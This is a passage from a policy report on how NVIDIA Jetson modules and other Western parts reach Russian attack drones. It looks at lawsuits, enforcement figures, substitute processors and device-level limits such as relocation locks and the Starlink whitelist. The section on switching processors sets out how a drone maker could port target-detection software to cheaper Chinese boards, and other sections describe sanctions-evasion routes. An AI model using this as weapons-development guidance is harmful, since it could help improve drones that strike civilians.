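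In May 2026 the companies being sued, which do not include NVIDIA, asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the suits. They argued in part that the plaintiffs had missed the filing deadline. A lawyer for the plaintiffs replied that Texas courts suspend such deadlines in wartime and that his clients had been living under bombardment. Curriden reported that the judge promised a decision "in the coming weeks", but no ruling appears to have become public.

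A second group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, a maker of networking equipment, in New York in August, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. The plaintiffs say Russian forces used its long-range wireless links in drone operations. The employment law firm Littler writes in *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* that more suits against technology companies may follow.

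Plaintiffs bringing a similar claim against NVIDIA would probably have to connect the company's conduct to the particular weapon that hurt them, and that connection is weak after two or three resales. A serial number that led to a distributor with a bad record would make it much stronger. Even an unsuccessful suit could help investigators if a court ordered the company to hand over its sales records.

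The US Senate has also voted to reward informants. It passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act without objection on May 20, 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). A person whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not retaliate against the informant. The House version left committee in April, but the House had not yet voted on it when NTD reported in late May.

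The bill's sponsors want to stop smuggling to China, but the rewards NTD describes are for reporting export-control violations, which would seem to include sending Jetsons to Russia. An employee of a trading firm knows things that an inspector couldn't learn from a shipping record. But the reward depends on the fine. BIS has fined six companies a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia since January 2025, according to *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), a report from YAC News, a little-known outlet. The average fine is about $930,000, so an informant would receive between $93,000 and $280,000. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed company, and an informant in a similar case would receive at least $25 million. A shell company in Hong Kong would probably pay no fine, so whoever reported it would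 get nothing.

### Has enforcement reduced the flow?

The best-known evidence that enforcement works comes from the Commerce Department official, who told Reuters that between January and May 2024, shipments of high-priority goods to Russia fell 28% through Hong Kong and 19% through mainland China. The official credited aggressive enforcement and the talks with manufacturers.

The figures come from an anonymous official, who declined to release the full data and whose department had an interest in showing success. It is also unclear whether the official was comparing May with January or the whole five months with an earlier period. If it was May with January, part of the drop may have been seasonal, because many Chinese exporters rush to ship goods before the Lunar New Year, which fell in February.

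Several other explanations are possible:

- Traders may have moved to other routes. A shipment that goes through Turkey or Kazakhstan instead of Hong Kong lowers the Hong Kong figure without reducing what Russia receives.
- Some may have changed the paperwork. If a trader declares computers as computer parts, the shipment drops out of the count of high-priority goods.
- Russian buyers may have switched to Chinese products, which are not transshipments if they come straight from a Chinese manufacturer.
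- Payment may have become harder. In December 2023 the US threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's military industry, and many Chinese banks became more cautious. This is also enforcement, but it works without anyone checking what a buyer does with the goods.

Even if enforcement caused the whole fall, a lot of trade remained. Customs records used in the same Reuters report show $750 million of high-priority goods passing through Hong Kong from August to December 2023, or $150 million a month. A 28% reduction would leave $108 million a month. NVIDIA products made up about $3.5 million of the original monthly total, and the same reduction would leave about $2.5 million. If a tenth of that were spent on Jetsons, it would buy more than 600 Orin Nano kits a month at today's price.

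There is less evidence from later years. Yle's total for NVIDIA goods can't easily be compared with the Hong Kong records, so it doesn't show a trend. The module in the S-71M left the factory in 2025, and YAC News reports that a drone shot down near Kyiv contained US chips dated March 2026. New parts are still getting through, but a few dated chips don't show whether the quantity has risen or fallen.

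BIS told the auditors that almost 20% of its Russia-related checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 were "non-favorable", and that this showed the checks were effective. Of the 676 checks, only 38 (5.6%) were unfavorable, meaning officers found signs of a violation, and another 94 (13.9%) were unverified, meaning officers could not complete the check. A high rate of bad results could mean that analysts choose targets well or that diversion is common, and BIS would need to check some shipments at random to tell which. The auditors concluded that BIS had no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

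Penalties have risen sharply, but mostly for reasons other than diversion. BIS reports civil and criminal penalties of about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Civil penalties made up $108 million of the 2025 total, including $95 million from one case against Cadence Design Systems, a US company that had supplied chip-design tools to listed parties in China. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and had closed only seven when the auditors reviewed them. Investigations generally take four to five years.

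Prices could be a better test of enforcement than shipments. If enforcement makes modules scarce in Russia, buyers there should pay more than buyers elsewhere, whichever route the goods take. However, there seem to be no published figures for what Russian drone makers pay for a Jetson. A high price alone would not show that enforcement works either, since customers in the EU complained of paying four times the normal price during an ordinary shortage.

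The markup would have to be large to deter drone makers. If two modules save six drones, as estimated earlier, a module is worth buying at any price up to three times the cost of a drone. For the maker of a $500 drone, that limit is $1,500, nearly four times the current price of an Orin Nano kit.

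## Could weapons makers switch to other processors?

A drone maker who cannot get a Jetson at a tolerable price can still use automated guidance. Other companies sell small computers that run the same kinds of neural network, some for less than half the price. What the maker loses by switching depends on what the weapon has to do and how much of its software relies on NVIDIA's hardware.

### What drone makers already use

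Many drones in Ukraine already carry cheaper computers than Jetson modules. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian FPV drone with an Orange Pi 5, a Chinese hobby board built around the Rockchip RK3588. The board costs $120 to $150, about a third of the price of an ordinary FPV drone. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a RUSI study based on interviews with 18 specialists, also reports that Russian FPVs use Orange Pi boards to keep flying through jamming.

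The usual Molniya uses very simple software. According to CSIS, the drone's tracker follows a moving, high-contrast patch that the operator has marked, and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. StateWatch calls it "a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence". The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, and Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the far more expensive Lancets. The Molniyas with Jetsons that appeared in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 are therefore an upgrade to a drone that Russia was already using in large numbers without Jetsons.

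Boards from the British company Raspberry Pi are also common. The reconnaissance version of the Molniya carries a Raspberry Pi 5 alongside a Chinese mini PC, according to ArmyInform's *Enemy adapted the “Molniya” drone for Aerial Reconnaissance* (2025). UNITED24 Media's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia’s Geran Strike Drone Despite Sanctions* dates their use in Russia's Shaheds to 2023. Some of these boards only relay video, so finding a Raspberry Pi is weaker evidence of automated targeting than finding an Orange Pi.

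Ukrainian makers also choose cheap hardware. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS says in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that there is no point in putting something sophisticated and expensive on a drone that flies once. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a vision module for roughly $70, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that the module handles the last 500 meters of the flight and adds 10–20% to the cost of a drone. Other Ukrainian developers have used the Raspberry Pi Zero or a board with Google's Coral accelerator.

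Reports differ on how well this hardware works. The Fourth Law's founder says one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80%, but he calls the result preliminary and has a product to sell. A Ukrainian drone commander who tested a guidance system of this kind told Forbes the results were "quite inconclusive", because the target had to stand out clearly from its background (Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025)). He thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also hit 80% of the time.

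It is also unclear how many drones have the feature. The Kyiv Independent calls it fairly standard on Ukrainian FPVs, while Tollast found that only a small percentage of tactical drones could lock onto a target by themselves. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%.

### Five alternatives

The table compares the Orin Nano with five alternatives. The performance ratings are the manufacturers' own and are for calculations with 8-bit numbers. The power figures are approximate. Memory prices have risen recently, so several of these boards now cost more than the launch prices listed.

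| Processor | Rated speed | Power | Price | Maker's country | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 33 TOPS (dense) | 7–25 W | $399 | US | Mature tools, many examples |
| Rockchip RK3588 on an Orange Pi 5 | 6 TOPS | About 10 W | $120–150 | China | Free converter, supports fewer kinds of network |
| Huawei Ascend 310 series on an Orange Pi AIpro | 8 or 20 TOPS | About 10 W | About $110 at launch (8 TOPS) | China | Huawei's own tools, few users outside China |
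| Hailo-8 accelerator on a Raspberry Pi 5 | 26 TOPS | About 2.5 W, plus up to 10 W for the Pi | $110 at launch, plus the Pi | Israel (Pi: UK) | Hailo's own compiler |
| Raspberry Pi 5 alone | No neural accelerator | Up to 10 W | From $60 at launch | UK | Runs ordinary Linux programs |
| AMD Xilinx Kria K26, a programmable logic chip | 1.4 TOPS | About 10 W | $199 at launch (kit) | US | Needs specialist engineers |

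CSIS writes that GPUs like the Jetson's are the most effective design for this work, and that other processors usually run AI software more slowly or less well. That is true of the Raspberry Pi and most Rockchip boards, but the Hailo-8 is an exception. It has nearly the Orin Nano's dense rating and uses much less power, because its circuits only run neural networks. This also makes it less flexible. The Hailo-8 keeps a network's weights in its own small memory, so it has to load a large network in pieces, which slows it down, and the Raspberry Pi must do all the other work.

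Programmable logic chips are the least likely replacement, because a designer has to configure their circuits for one job and few drone workshops have the skills to do it. Chips configured this way can react very quickly. TechSpot lists such chips in the Shahed MS001 alongside its Jetson, so they did not replace the module in that drone.

A drone maker could also use an older Jetson and keep most of the NVIDIA software. The Russian Klyn attack drone acquires targets automatically with a Jetson TX2, the 2017 model found in the Lancet, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*. Cutting off only the newest modules would not prevent this.

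### What a weaker chip can do

Once a person has picked a target, following it takes little computing power. The Institute for the Study of War counts terminal guidance and target locking among the narrow tasks that trained models can do without much processing power or memory. A Rockchip processor is fast enough for this, and the Molniya's contrast tracker needs even less computing power.

Searching a wide area is harder, because the software has to examine the image at full resolution to find distant vehicles. A 4K camera produces images of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. A detector that takes squares of 640 pixels needs 6 × 4 = 24 of them to cover one image. With Ultralytics' timings for its smallest current model, one full scan takes

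24 × 3.8 ms = 91 ms on the Orin Nano,

24 × 41.2 ms = 989 ms on the Rockchip.

A drone flying at 30 meters a second covers about 3 meters between scans with the Orin Nano and 30 meters with the Rockchip. If the camera sees several hundred meters ahead, even the Rockchip scans a parked truck several times before the drone reaches it. The Rockchip is more likely to miss a vehicle that appears briefly between trees, and scanning leaves its neural processor no time for other work.

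A faster chip is useful only if the camera is good enough. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's combat footage comes from cheap analog cameras, and that models can tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian. The article attributes the lack of full autonomy to the limits of onboard computers, but the cameras are also part of the problem, since no processor can recover details they did not record.

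Visual navigation falls somewhere in between. Matching the ground to stored images every second or two, rather than 30 times a second, may be enough to fix the drone's position if other sensors track its movement in the meantime. A weaker chip can do this with smaller images, but less accurately over fields or snow, where there are few landmarks.

The Jetson's advantage is greatest in a drone that runs several tasks at once, such as the V2U, which navigates without satellite signals, searches for targets and, CSIS suspects, recognizes other V2Us by the markings painted on their wings. Its detector is YOLOv5, an older relative of the models timed above, and Rockchip publishes a version for its own chips. Russia could probably move the detector to an Orange Pi, but the board might not be able to run the other tasks at the same time. Two Orange Pis would still cost less than one Orin Nano kit,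 but the designers would have to divide the program between them and allow for the extra weight and power use.

### What it costs to switch

A trained network can run on many kinds of chip. To move it, an engineer saves it in a common exchange format and runs it through the new chip maker's converter, which translates each layer into operations the chip can perform. If the chip does not support a layer, the engineer has to replace that layer or run it on the slower general-purpose processor.

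The network may also need compressing. Training normally uses 16- or 32-bit numbers, while most small accelerators work best with 8-bit ones. The converter runs sample images through the network to find the range of values in each layer, then rounds the numbers to fit. If all the samples show summer daylight, the compressed network may do badly at dusk or in snow. The engineer therefore has to compare it with the original on varied test images and retrain the network if it loses too much accuracy. For a popular detector, most of this is automatic and may take only days.

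The rest of the program can take longer to move. Developers who use a Jetson often write code for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, to decode video, resize images or match terrain. CUDA code does not run on Rockchip, Huawei or Hailo processors, so developers have to rewrite it. A new board may also need different camera drivers, connectors, cooling and power supply. Some suppliers make the hardware easier to switch. Mixtile, for example, sells an RK3588 module that plugs into the same type of connector as the small Jetsons, although a carrier board may still need changes.

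Then the maker has to test the weapon again, because a different processor changes the delay between detecting the target and steering toward it. The Rockchip takes 37 milliseconds longer to process each image, and in that time a drone flying at 30 meters a second travels just over a meter. If the steering software does not allow for the delay, the drone may swing from side to side on its final approach.

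No drone maker seems to have published the cost of such a switch, but a rough example shows how it depends on the size of the production run. Suppose five engineers work on it for six months at $5,000 a month each:

5 × 6 × $5,000 = $150,000.

Replacing a $399 kit with a $150 board saves $249 per drone, so the switch pays for itself after about 600 drones. For a run of 100 cruise missiles, after counting the saving on the board, it would add about $1,250 to the cost of each missile, which is very little for a weapon of that kind. In both cases, the six months the switch takes probably matter more to the maker than the money.

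Makers who design their weapons so that the processor can be replaced can switch faster. If the AI computer sends standard steering commands to a separate flight controller, the controller can follow them whichever chip produced them. The Ukrainian company Dwarf Engineering sells its guidance module with software for quick integration into different FPV models, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones*.

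### Dependence on China

Rockchip and Huawei are both Chinese, so a Russian maker that switched to either would depend less on smuggled American products and more on Chinese policy. Russia has no obvious way to avoid this dependence. www1.ru's *Russian-Developed 40x40mm Mini-Computer for UAVs* (2024) reports that the Grape Pi, a drone computer designed at a university laboratory in occupied Crimea, uses the H616, a processor from the Chinese company Allwinner. According to Levytska, Ukrainian military intelligence judged in August 2026 that Russia still could not fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own.

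CSIS's count of processors from Russian drones may understate dependence on China because it sorts chips by the location of a company's headquarters. Of 465 processors recorded by January 2026, almost 57% came from companies based in the United States and more than a fifth from Swiss ones, while China was not in the top three. The count also includes every chip that could in theory run AI software. Much of the Swiss share probably consists of STM32 chips from STMicroelectronics, which are common in flight controllers and have been found in the Molniya. Tollast notes that STMicroelectronics has expanded production in China, and a Chinese company, ArteryTek, now makes a comparable chip. CSIS also calls China the main channel through which Western chips reach Russia.

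China is even more important for the rest of the drone. Tollast puts China's share of the world market for small multirotor drones and their parts at about 80%, and its share of neodymium, the metal in the motors' magnets, at around 90%. A flight controller and speed controller that meet US rules against Chinese components cost more than $180 together, while a comparable Chinese pair costs $70. Some other parts cost up to ten times as much as their Chinese equivalents. A Russian factory could therefore replace its Jetsons far more easily than its motors.

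China has its own controls on drone parts. In September 2024 it restricted exports of flight controllers, motors, radio modules, navigation cameras and carbon frames to Russia and Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. That list does not mention general-purpose computers such as the Orange Pi. Since June 30, 2026, exporters of drones and drone parts have also had to tell customs what the goods are for and give full details of the recipient, according to *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US*. In August, China began reviewing exports of listed drone parts to the United States case by case (Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026)).

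The controls seem to have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Ukrainians trying to buy Chinese fiber-optic cable have reported that Russians outbid them after the seller had accepted their offer, according to Tollast, citing The Economist. In the first half of 2024, before the September restrictions, China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million, 72 times its direct sales to Ukraine. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because Ukraine bought many Chinese drones through other countries.

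Sellers can also disguise what they ship. Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) reports that antennas in Shahed wreckage were labelled for "grain combine harvesters", probably to get them past Chinese customs. An Orange Pi would hardly need a false label, since it is an ordinary computer.

The controls do raise prices for everyone. Tollast cites reports that some parts tripled in price by early 2024, and Asia Business Daily's *Drone Parts Prices Double* describes another jump in 2025, when small Chinese suppliers struggled with complicated permits. If China added computer boards to its list and enforced the rule against Russia, losing the Jetson would be a much bigger problem, because the cheapest substitutes would also be harder to get.

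### When losing one product would matter

Losing the Jetson would delay a weapon if its software relied heavily on CUDA and its maker had few modules in stock and no second design ready. This is more likely for the V2U than for an FPV drone that already uses an Orange Pi. The delay would end when engineers finished the new version, but if engineers were scarce, the work could delay other projects too. Investigators could look for a period when V2U launches fell but launches of similar drones without Jetsons did not. Wreckage from after that period should then contain a different processor with recent production codes.

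A lasting increase in cost is less likely, since several substitutes are cheaper than the Orin Nano. Costs would stay higher only for a weapon that needs the Jetson's speed, because its maker would have to pay smugglers more or fit several smaller boards. Purchase records from Russian factories would be the best evidence of such an increase. Retail prices would be less useful because a worldwide memory shortage can also raise them.

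A weapon that had to search, navigate and process several sensors at once would become less capable if the new hardware could not keep up. The loss could last for years, although faster Chinese chips and more efficient neural networks would gradually reduce it. It would matter only where the Jetson's extra speed had improved results in combat, which nobody has shown publicly for the V2U or the Molniya.

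A fall in the number of Jetsons found in wreckage would not show that the weapons had become less capable, since makers might have switched processors without losing performance. Hit rates before and after a switch would be better evidence, but they also depend on jamming, weather and pilots' skill. A laboratory could make a cleaner comparison by taking the software from a recovered module, converting it for an Orange Pi and running both versions on the same flight video. The difference in missed targets and position errors would show how much the weapon had depended on the Jetson.

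## What happened when other commercial equipment was given built-in limits?

The rules and checks described so far apply to people, covering who may buy a module, what they must promise and whether an inspector visits them. A device-level control is a restriction built into the product's hardware or firmware, so it stays with the product however often it is resold. Manufacturers and governments have tried such limits on other equipment, with very uneven results. One limit has lasted since the 1990s, but the maker of another removed it after 20 months.

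### Satellite receivers and thermal cameras

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The calculation is the same in a car and in a ballistic missile, but the missile moves much faster, so Western governments based a rule on that difference. Originally, a receiver counted as missile equipment if it worked at more than 1,000 knots (about 515 meters a second) and above 18 kilometers. Engineers still call these figures the CoCom limits, after the Cold War export-control body that preceded the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 countries, now sets the threshold for airborne receivers at 600 meters a second.

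Manufacturers apply the limit in firmware, which stops the receiver from reporting its position when its calculated speed exceeds the permitted maximum. The Swiss company u-blox, for example, lists a maximum of 500 meters a second for its widely used M8 receivers. Manufacturers can supply an unrestricted version to a licensed customer, such as a company that builds satellites. Some manufacturers applied the old rule too broadly and cut off their receivers above 18 kilometers at any speed, so hobbyists lost track of their weather balloons in mid-flight.

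This limit has lasted because hardly anyone with a lawful use wants to exceed it. Skilled teams have built receivers without it, but most weapons in this report would not need such a receiver. A Shahed flies at roughly 50 meters a second, a tenth of the u-blox maximum, and even a subsonic cruise missile flies at less than 340 meters a second.

The limit on thermal cameras, which form images from heat and so work at night, affects drones more directly. The Wassenaar list exempts common uncooled cameras that deliver no more than nine images a second, while faster ones often need an export license. Manufacturers sell many models in both a slow and a fast version and set the rate at the factory. A drone flying at 30 meters a second travels 3.3 meters between images if its camera delivers nine a second, and 1 meter if it delivers 30. The slow version is good enough to find a lost hiker or a roof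 leak, but hard to use for hitting a moving vehicle.

A buyer who wants a faster camera can often get one from China, which is not a Wassenaar member. The Mavic 3 Thermal, a drone used by both armies in Ukraine, has a thermal camera that delivers 30 images a second. It is sold by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the small-drone market. China has restricted exports of some thermal cameras for drones since 2023, but through rules about buyers, not a limit in the camera. There seems to be no public count of how many slow cameras their owners have sped up, but few weapons makers would need to do this while fast ones are on sale.

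The Wassenaar list also exempts certain car cameras if they have a mechanism that disables them when someone removes them from the vehicle. The exporter accepts a built-in limit in exchange for easier export. Japan has made a similar arrangement with the makers of much larger machines.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal parts precisely, for car engines as well as missiles. Japan is one of the main producers, and its economy ministry, METI, worries that a buyer will move a machine to a weapons plant after the sale. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について（お知らせ）* (2009), a notice to exporters, sets terms for a "relocation detector". The manufacturer must guarantee that the machine will stop working if somebody moves it to another factory, building or even floor. Restarting it requires a code that the manufacturer holds and may not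 release without the exporter's consent. Before consenting, the exporter must check that the user is keeping its written assurances. In return, the user may move the machine within the country without asking permission, as long as the owner and user stay the same.

Several companies fit detectors to their whole range. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Mazak's US company announced it was installing them on all new machines, and that its president acknowledged some customers might be reluctant to buy them. DMG Mori, a German-Japanese manufacturer, says it equips all its machines with GPS-based detectors. Some detectors also respond to shaking. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) shows a label warning that strong vibration will stop the machine, so an honest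 owner could lose production after a forklift accident.

In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), the trade bodies Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC told the ministry that a machine whose relocation detector has been triggered cannot cut metal and therefore poses no security risk. They asked the ministry to stop treating unauthorized moves of such machines as breaches of the user's assurances if the exporter sent photographs of the locked control panel. They also conceded that machine tools accounted for almost all such breaches. The request suggests that detectors have caught some unauthorized moves, but it came from an industry seeking lighter duties and included no figures on how many machines had stayed locked.

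Evidence from Russia is less encouraging but hard to interpret. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80% probably arrived before the 2022 invasion and about 280 after it. The total includes machines of many ages from many manufacturers, so it doesn't show how often detectors fail.

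Tsugami, a Japanese maker of precision lathes, is a more recent case. *Yen don't stink* (Zayakin, 2025) used customs records to show that exports of its machines and parts to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mostly through China. Only four of the 206 shipments in 2024 contained used goods. The Kyiv Independent reported that a Japanese investigation then found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. A Ukrainian official said that about 30 had turned up in Russia. Japan ordered Tsugami to drop the intermediaries and to stop supporting its machines in Russia, since nobody could disable them remotely.

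Those machines either had no relocation detector or had one that somebody got past, with or without the proper code. Either way, the maker had no later chance to stop them, because a relocation lock acts when the machine is moved, and after a successful restart the machine can run for years without any contact with its maker.

Investigators also find the detectors' failures more easily than their successes, because a working lathe may appear in a factory's promotional video, while a locked one sits in a warehouse or goes for scrap. The public evidence shows that restricted Japanese machines reach Russian industry, but it doesn't show what share of diverted machines the detectors have stopped.

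Russian buyers can also avoid detectors by buying old machines or new Chinese ones. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* describes a dealer in Shenzhen offering Tsugami machines from 2001 and 2005, before METI's notice. An expert quoted there estimated that China had received more than 100,000 of the 200,000 machines Tsugami had delivered worldwide, so there are many old ones to buy. Chinese manufacturers offer new machines, and China supplied 80–90% of Russia's machine-tool imports in 2023 and 2024, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*.

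Many of the Chinese machines contain a Japanese or German controller. ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders* traces machines sold to Russian military suppliers under invented brand names back to Chinese and Taiwanese factories, which had fitted them with Fanuc and Siemens controllers. Fanuc requires customers to promise in writing that they will not supply its controllers to Russia. But Fanuc sells only the controller and another company builds the machine around it, so a detector that Mazak fits to its own lathes does not cover these machines. NVIDIA is in the same position when it sells a bare module to a company like Leetop. Russian arms manufacturers are developing their own controllers, although one factory said it preferred Fanuc because operators were easier to find and train.

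Detectors add expense and work for honest sellers. In 2014 METI began to require them on certain machines exported to foreign dealers as stock, before there is a final buyer. The rule made stock sales to China and India possible, but it also applied to countries where exporters had previously sold without detectors. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015) asked the ministry to exempt seven of them, including Thailand and Taiwan. Companies had told CISTEC that small lathes with a detector could no longer compete on price, and that firms without a local service network had to send someone from Japan to enter the code.

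### Two limits that their makers removed

In 2013 DJI began programming its drones to stay away from airports, and it later extended the system to prisons, power plants and other sensitive sites. The drone used satellite navigation to check its position against a stored map, and would not take off in or fly into a closed zone. In some zones, a pilot with a verified account could lift the restriction online. In the strictest zones, the pilot had to send DJI proof of permission and wait.

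In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. US law had never required the blocks. DJI argued that pilots should be responsible for their own flights now that drones had to broadcast an identification signal that authorities could use to find them. The blocks had also delayed people with a good reason to fly, including emergency services.

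Nobody has published a good measure of how many dangerous flights the old system prevented. It probably stopped many careless beginners, who weren't trying to get around it. But a DJI drone still struck a firefighting plane over Los Angeles four days before the announcement, in airspace that the authorities had temporarily closed.

The system's weaknesses were clearer in war. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked DJI to block the drones that Russian troops were using. DJI replied that it could stop its drones from flying over Ukraine if the government formally asked, but that this would ground Ukrainian drones too. The restriction would also affect only drones whose owners connected them to the internet and updated them. Russian troops later used altered software that removed DJI's flight limits.

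In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for games, NVIDIA released a card that detected the calculations for mining Ethereum and ran them at about half speed. It later added this limit to several other models and sold separate products to miners. The limit relied on the chip, its firmware and NVIDIA's driver software, and only NVIDIA was supposed to be able to remove it.

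Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally lifted the limit in one of its own driver releases, and by May 2022 miners had defeated it completely on most of the affected cards. That September, Ethereum changed to a system that does not need mining, and in October NVIDIA removed the limiter. For a time the limiter reduced what miners could earn from a card, but its effect on shortages is difficult to isolate because chip supply, demand from gamers and the price of Ethereum were also changing.

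### Starlink's whitelist in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects users through a small dish called a terminal. SpaceX blocked the service inside Russia, but smuggled terminals worked once they were close to the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). A block based on location could not easily separate the Russian and Ukrainian armies, because they were fighting in the same place.

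*The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian troops were using Starlink at fixed positions by the end of 2023 and began guiding drones with it on a large scale in December 2025. On January 26, 2026, a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours.

Ukraine and SpaceX responded in two steps. By January 31, the service had stopped working for terminals moving faster than 90 kilometers an hour, The Insider reports. This blocked its use on most drones but not in trenches. SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk wrote on February 1 that the steps against Russian use seemed to have worked, according to TechSpot. The second step was a whitelist, for which Ukraine collects the identifiers of approved terminals and SpaceX refuses service in Ukraine to all others. Soldiers register through a military data system, and civilians through post offices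 and public service centers. SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on February 5, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute. Accounts that date the cutoff to February 1 probably refer to the speed limit.

The whitelist is not strictly a device-level control, because the check takes place in SpaceX's network and the terminal itself stays as it was.

Ukrainian users had some trouble at first. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian battlefield operations crippled after Starlink service cut*, a press officer for one brigade described short communication failures. Most came from clerks typing terminal numbers with Cyrillic letters instead of Latin ones. Units that had not registered their privately bought terminals in time also lost service, and the list changed only once a day, according to UNN. Still, OSW reports that there were no serious problems, since the vast majority of users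 had registered.

The effect on Russian forces was much larger. Serhii Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defense minister, called it a "catastrophe" and said assaults had stopped in many areas. He was not a neutral source, but Ukraine's gains in the following days are consistent with a serious disruption. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometers between February 11 and 15. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s quiet counteroffensive took 745 square km. Russia’s dead Starlink is how* (2026), Ukrainian officials say Ukraine gained 745 square kilometers in six months of fighting in the southeast, while the Institute for the Study of War counted about 627. If the February figure covers the same area, roughly 30% of the six-month gain came in those five days.

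Other causes contributed to those gains. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) calls the cutoff "a strong catalyst" but not the main cause. Ukraine had planned the offensive well in advance and launched it by January 29, before the cutoff. It had also been destroying Russian air defenses for months. Across the whole front, Russia's average advance fell from 9.76 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2025 to 2.9 in the same months of 2026, but the 2026 figure includes January, before the cutoff.

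CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the Kremlin restricted Telegram, a messaging app many of its troops relied on, at about the same time, which makes the effect of the Starlink restrictions harder to measure. No published study separates the two. The Institute for the Study of War did find that the Starlink restrictions forced Russian drone crews to use more conspicuous antennas, which made them easier to find and attack.

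Russia recovered gradually. OSW reports that by February 9 Russia had begun sending other satellite terminals to the front. Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted* includes a Ukrainian drone commander's prediction that finding an alternative would take about six months. He seems to have been roughly right, since Euromaidan Press describes Russian command and control returning over the summer.

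Losing Starlink may also have made onboard computers more valuable to Russia. RFE/RL lists autonomous guidance among the methods that Russian forces could still use. Before the cutoff, Russia had put Starlink terminals on some Molniya drones. By May, according to Ukraine, it was testing the AI-guided Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia. Losing the radio link would have given designers an obvious reason to try a Jetson, though the sequence does not prove that the cutoff led to the change.

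Russian intelligence also paid people in Ukraine to register terminals. In February, Ukraine's security service, the SSU, detained a couple who had allegedly agreed to do it for $30 each, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026). In July, the SSU reported that a network in Kyiv had activated 76 terminals. It later accused a man in Dnipro of activating more than 1,000 in other people's names, and says it blocked all of the terminals he had registered. Russia was using thousands of terminals before the whitelist, so a single recruiter could have replaced a significant part of them.

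Khimich concludes that a service freely open to civilians cannot reliably keep hostile users out. That is fair if "reliably" means completely, and the Dnipro case supports it. But the whitelist was still a considerable success for a wartime measure, because it deprived an army of its best communications for months with little disadvantage to the other side.

The same power can also hurt approved users. On the night of October 13–14, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, when they flew too fast. The limit was first 160 kilometers an hour and fell to between 60 and 80 the next day, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian corps canceled some drone missions. Militarnyi's *Restrictions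 on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX acted at the White House's request and gave no warning. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* calls the cause unclear and quotes a Ukrainian defense ministry source who said that service on the move had returned within days.

### Why some limits held better

| Limit | Where the check takes place | Who can lift it | How well it held |
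|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and altitude in satellite receivers | Firmware | Maker, for licensed customers | Still standard, but too high to affect drones |
| Nine images a second in thermal cameras | Factory setting | Maker, for licensed customers | Still in use, but Chinese makers sell faster cameras |
| Relocation lock in machine tools | Sensor and controller in the machine | Maker, with the exporter's consent | Share stopped unknown; Japanese machines still reach Russia |
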